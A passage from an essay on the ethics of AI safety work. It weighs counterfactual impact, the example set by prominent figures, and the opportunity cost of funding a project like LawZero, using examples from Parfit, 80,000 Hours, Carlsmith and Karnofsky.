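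Parfit also doesn't think that people should join every worthwhile effort. In another of his examples, altruists fill a cart with water for thirsty men in the desert, and somebody arrives with one more pint when the cart is already full. That person has no reason to pour it in. A safety group considering building yet another robot simulator may be in the same position.

### Examples and warnings

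Some effects of an act depend on who does it. 80,000 Hours warns that taking a harmful job for good reasons can make the job more acceptable to people who have no such reasons, especially if the first person is doing something unusual in front of a large audience. Bengio is one of the best-known critics of AI agents. If he released a powerful predictor without restrictions, other developers could cite him when they did the same. A company that released an identical predictor would set much less of an example, so Bengio's release would do some extra harm even if the company would otherwise have released the same technology.

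Building a technology can also affect how seriously people take its builders' warnings. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) estimates a double-digit percentage chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He still took a job there, helping to design its model's character, and planned to accept shares for the time being, though he acknowledged that they could bias him. Commenters noted that a warning can be more convincing when it would cost the speaker money, at least among colleagues who own the same shares. But outsiders often hear AI companies' warnings as advertising. LawZero is a nonprofit, so its staff have no shares in it to bias them, though it uses computing donated by Nvidia.

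Refusing to build something can also serve as a warning to others. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, discussed this in an interview quoted in the comments on Carlsmith's post. If he ran an AI company and couldn't tell whether a powerful system was dangerous, he said, his decision whether to pause would depend largely on what a pause could accomplish. Governments and competitors might take it as a serious warning, or they might laugh at the "safety doomers" and carry on. A small group's refusal would delay the technology very little, so most of its value would depend on how others reacted.

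### What the same researcher would do instead

Low impact makes work futile only if the same people or money could do more elsewhere. The value of the best alternative given up is called the opportunity cost. Parfit gives the example of voting. By one estimate, a single American voter in a large, closely fought state had a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. He argued that even this chance could justify voting, because the result would affect 200 million Americans.

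A small chance of success doesn't settle whether to fund LawZero, because it matters how small the chance is. 80,000 Hours estimated that giving $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save about seven lives, or roughly $7,000 a life. Suppose LawZero's $35 million bought a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people. That would save 100 lives on average, at $350,000 each, so the malaria charity would save 50 times as many lives per dollar. If the chance was one in 100, the cost would be $3,500 a life, and LawZero would save twice as many lives per dollar as the charity.

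Most researchers would choose between more similar projects. A better robot simulator might do ten times as much good per year as a benchmark for rare failures. But if companies will produce the simulator four months later anyway, and nobody else will write the benchmark for five years, writing the benchmark does one and a half times as much good as building the simulator. The researcher should write the benchmark, for the same reason that the fifth rescuer should leave the miners to the other four.

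The effect on harm also depends on what a new hire would otherwise have done. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rejects the argument that harmful work at an AI company makes no difference because so many people apply for the jobs. Someone who gets an offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that these companies are short of talent. If that's right, LawZero slows a company slightly whenever it hires an engineer who would otherwise have trained agents there. If it hires someone who would otherwise have tested those agents for a government institute, it doesn't slow the company, and the institute loses a tester.
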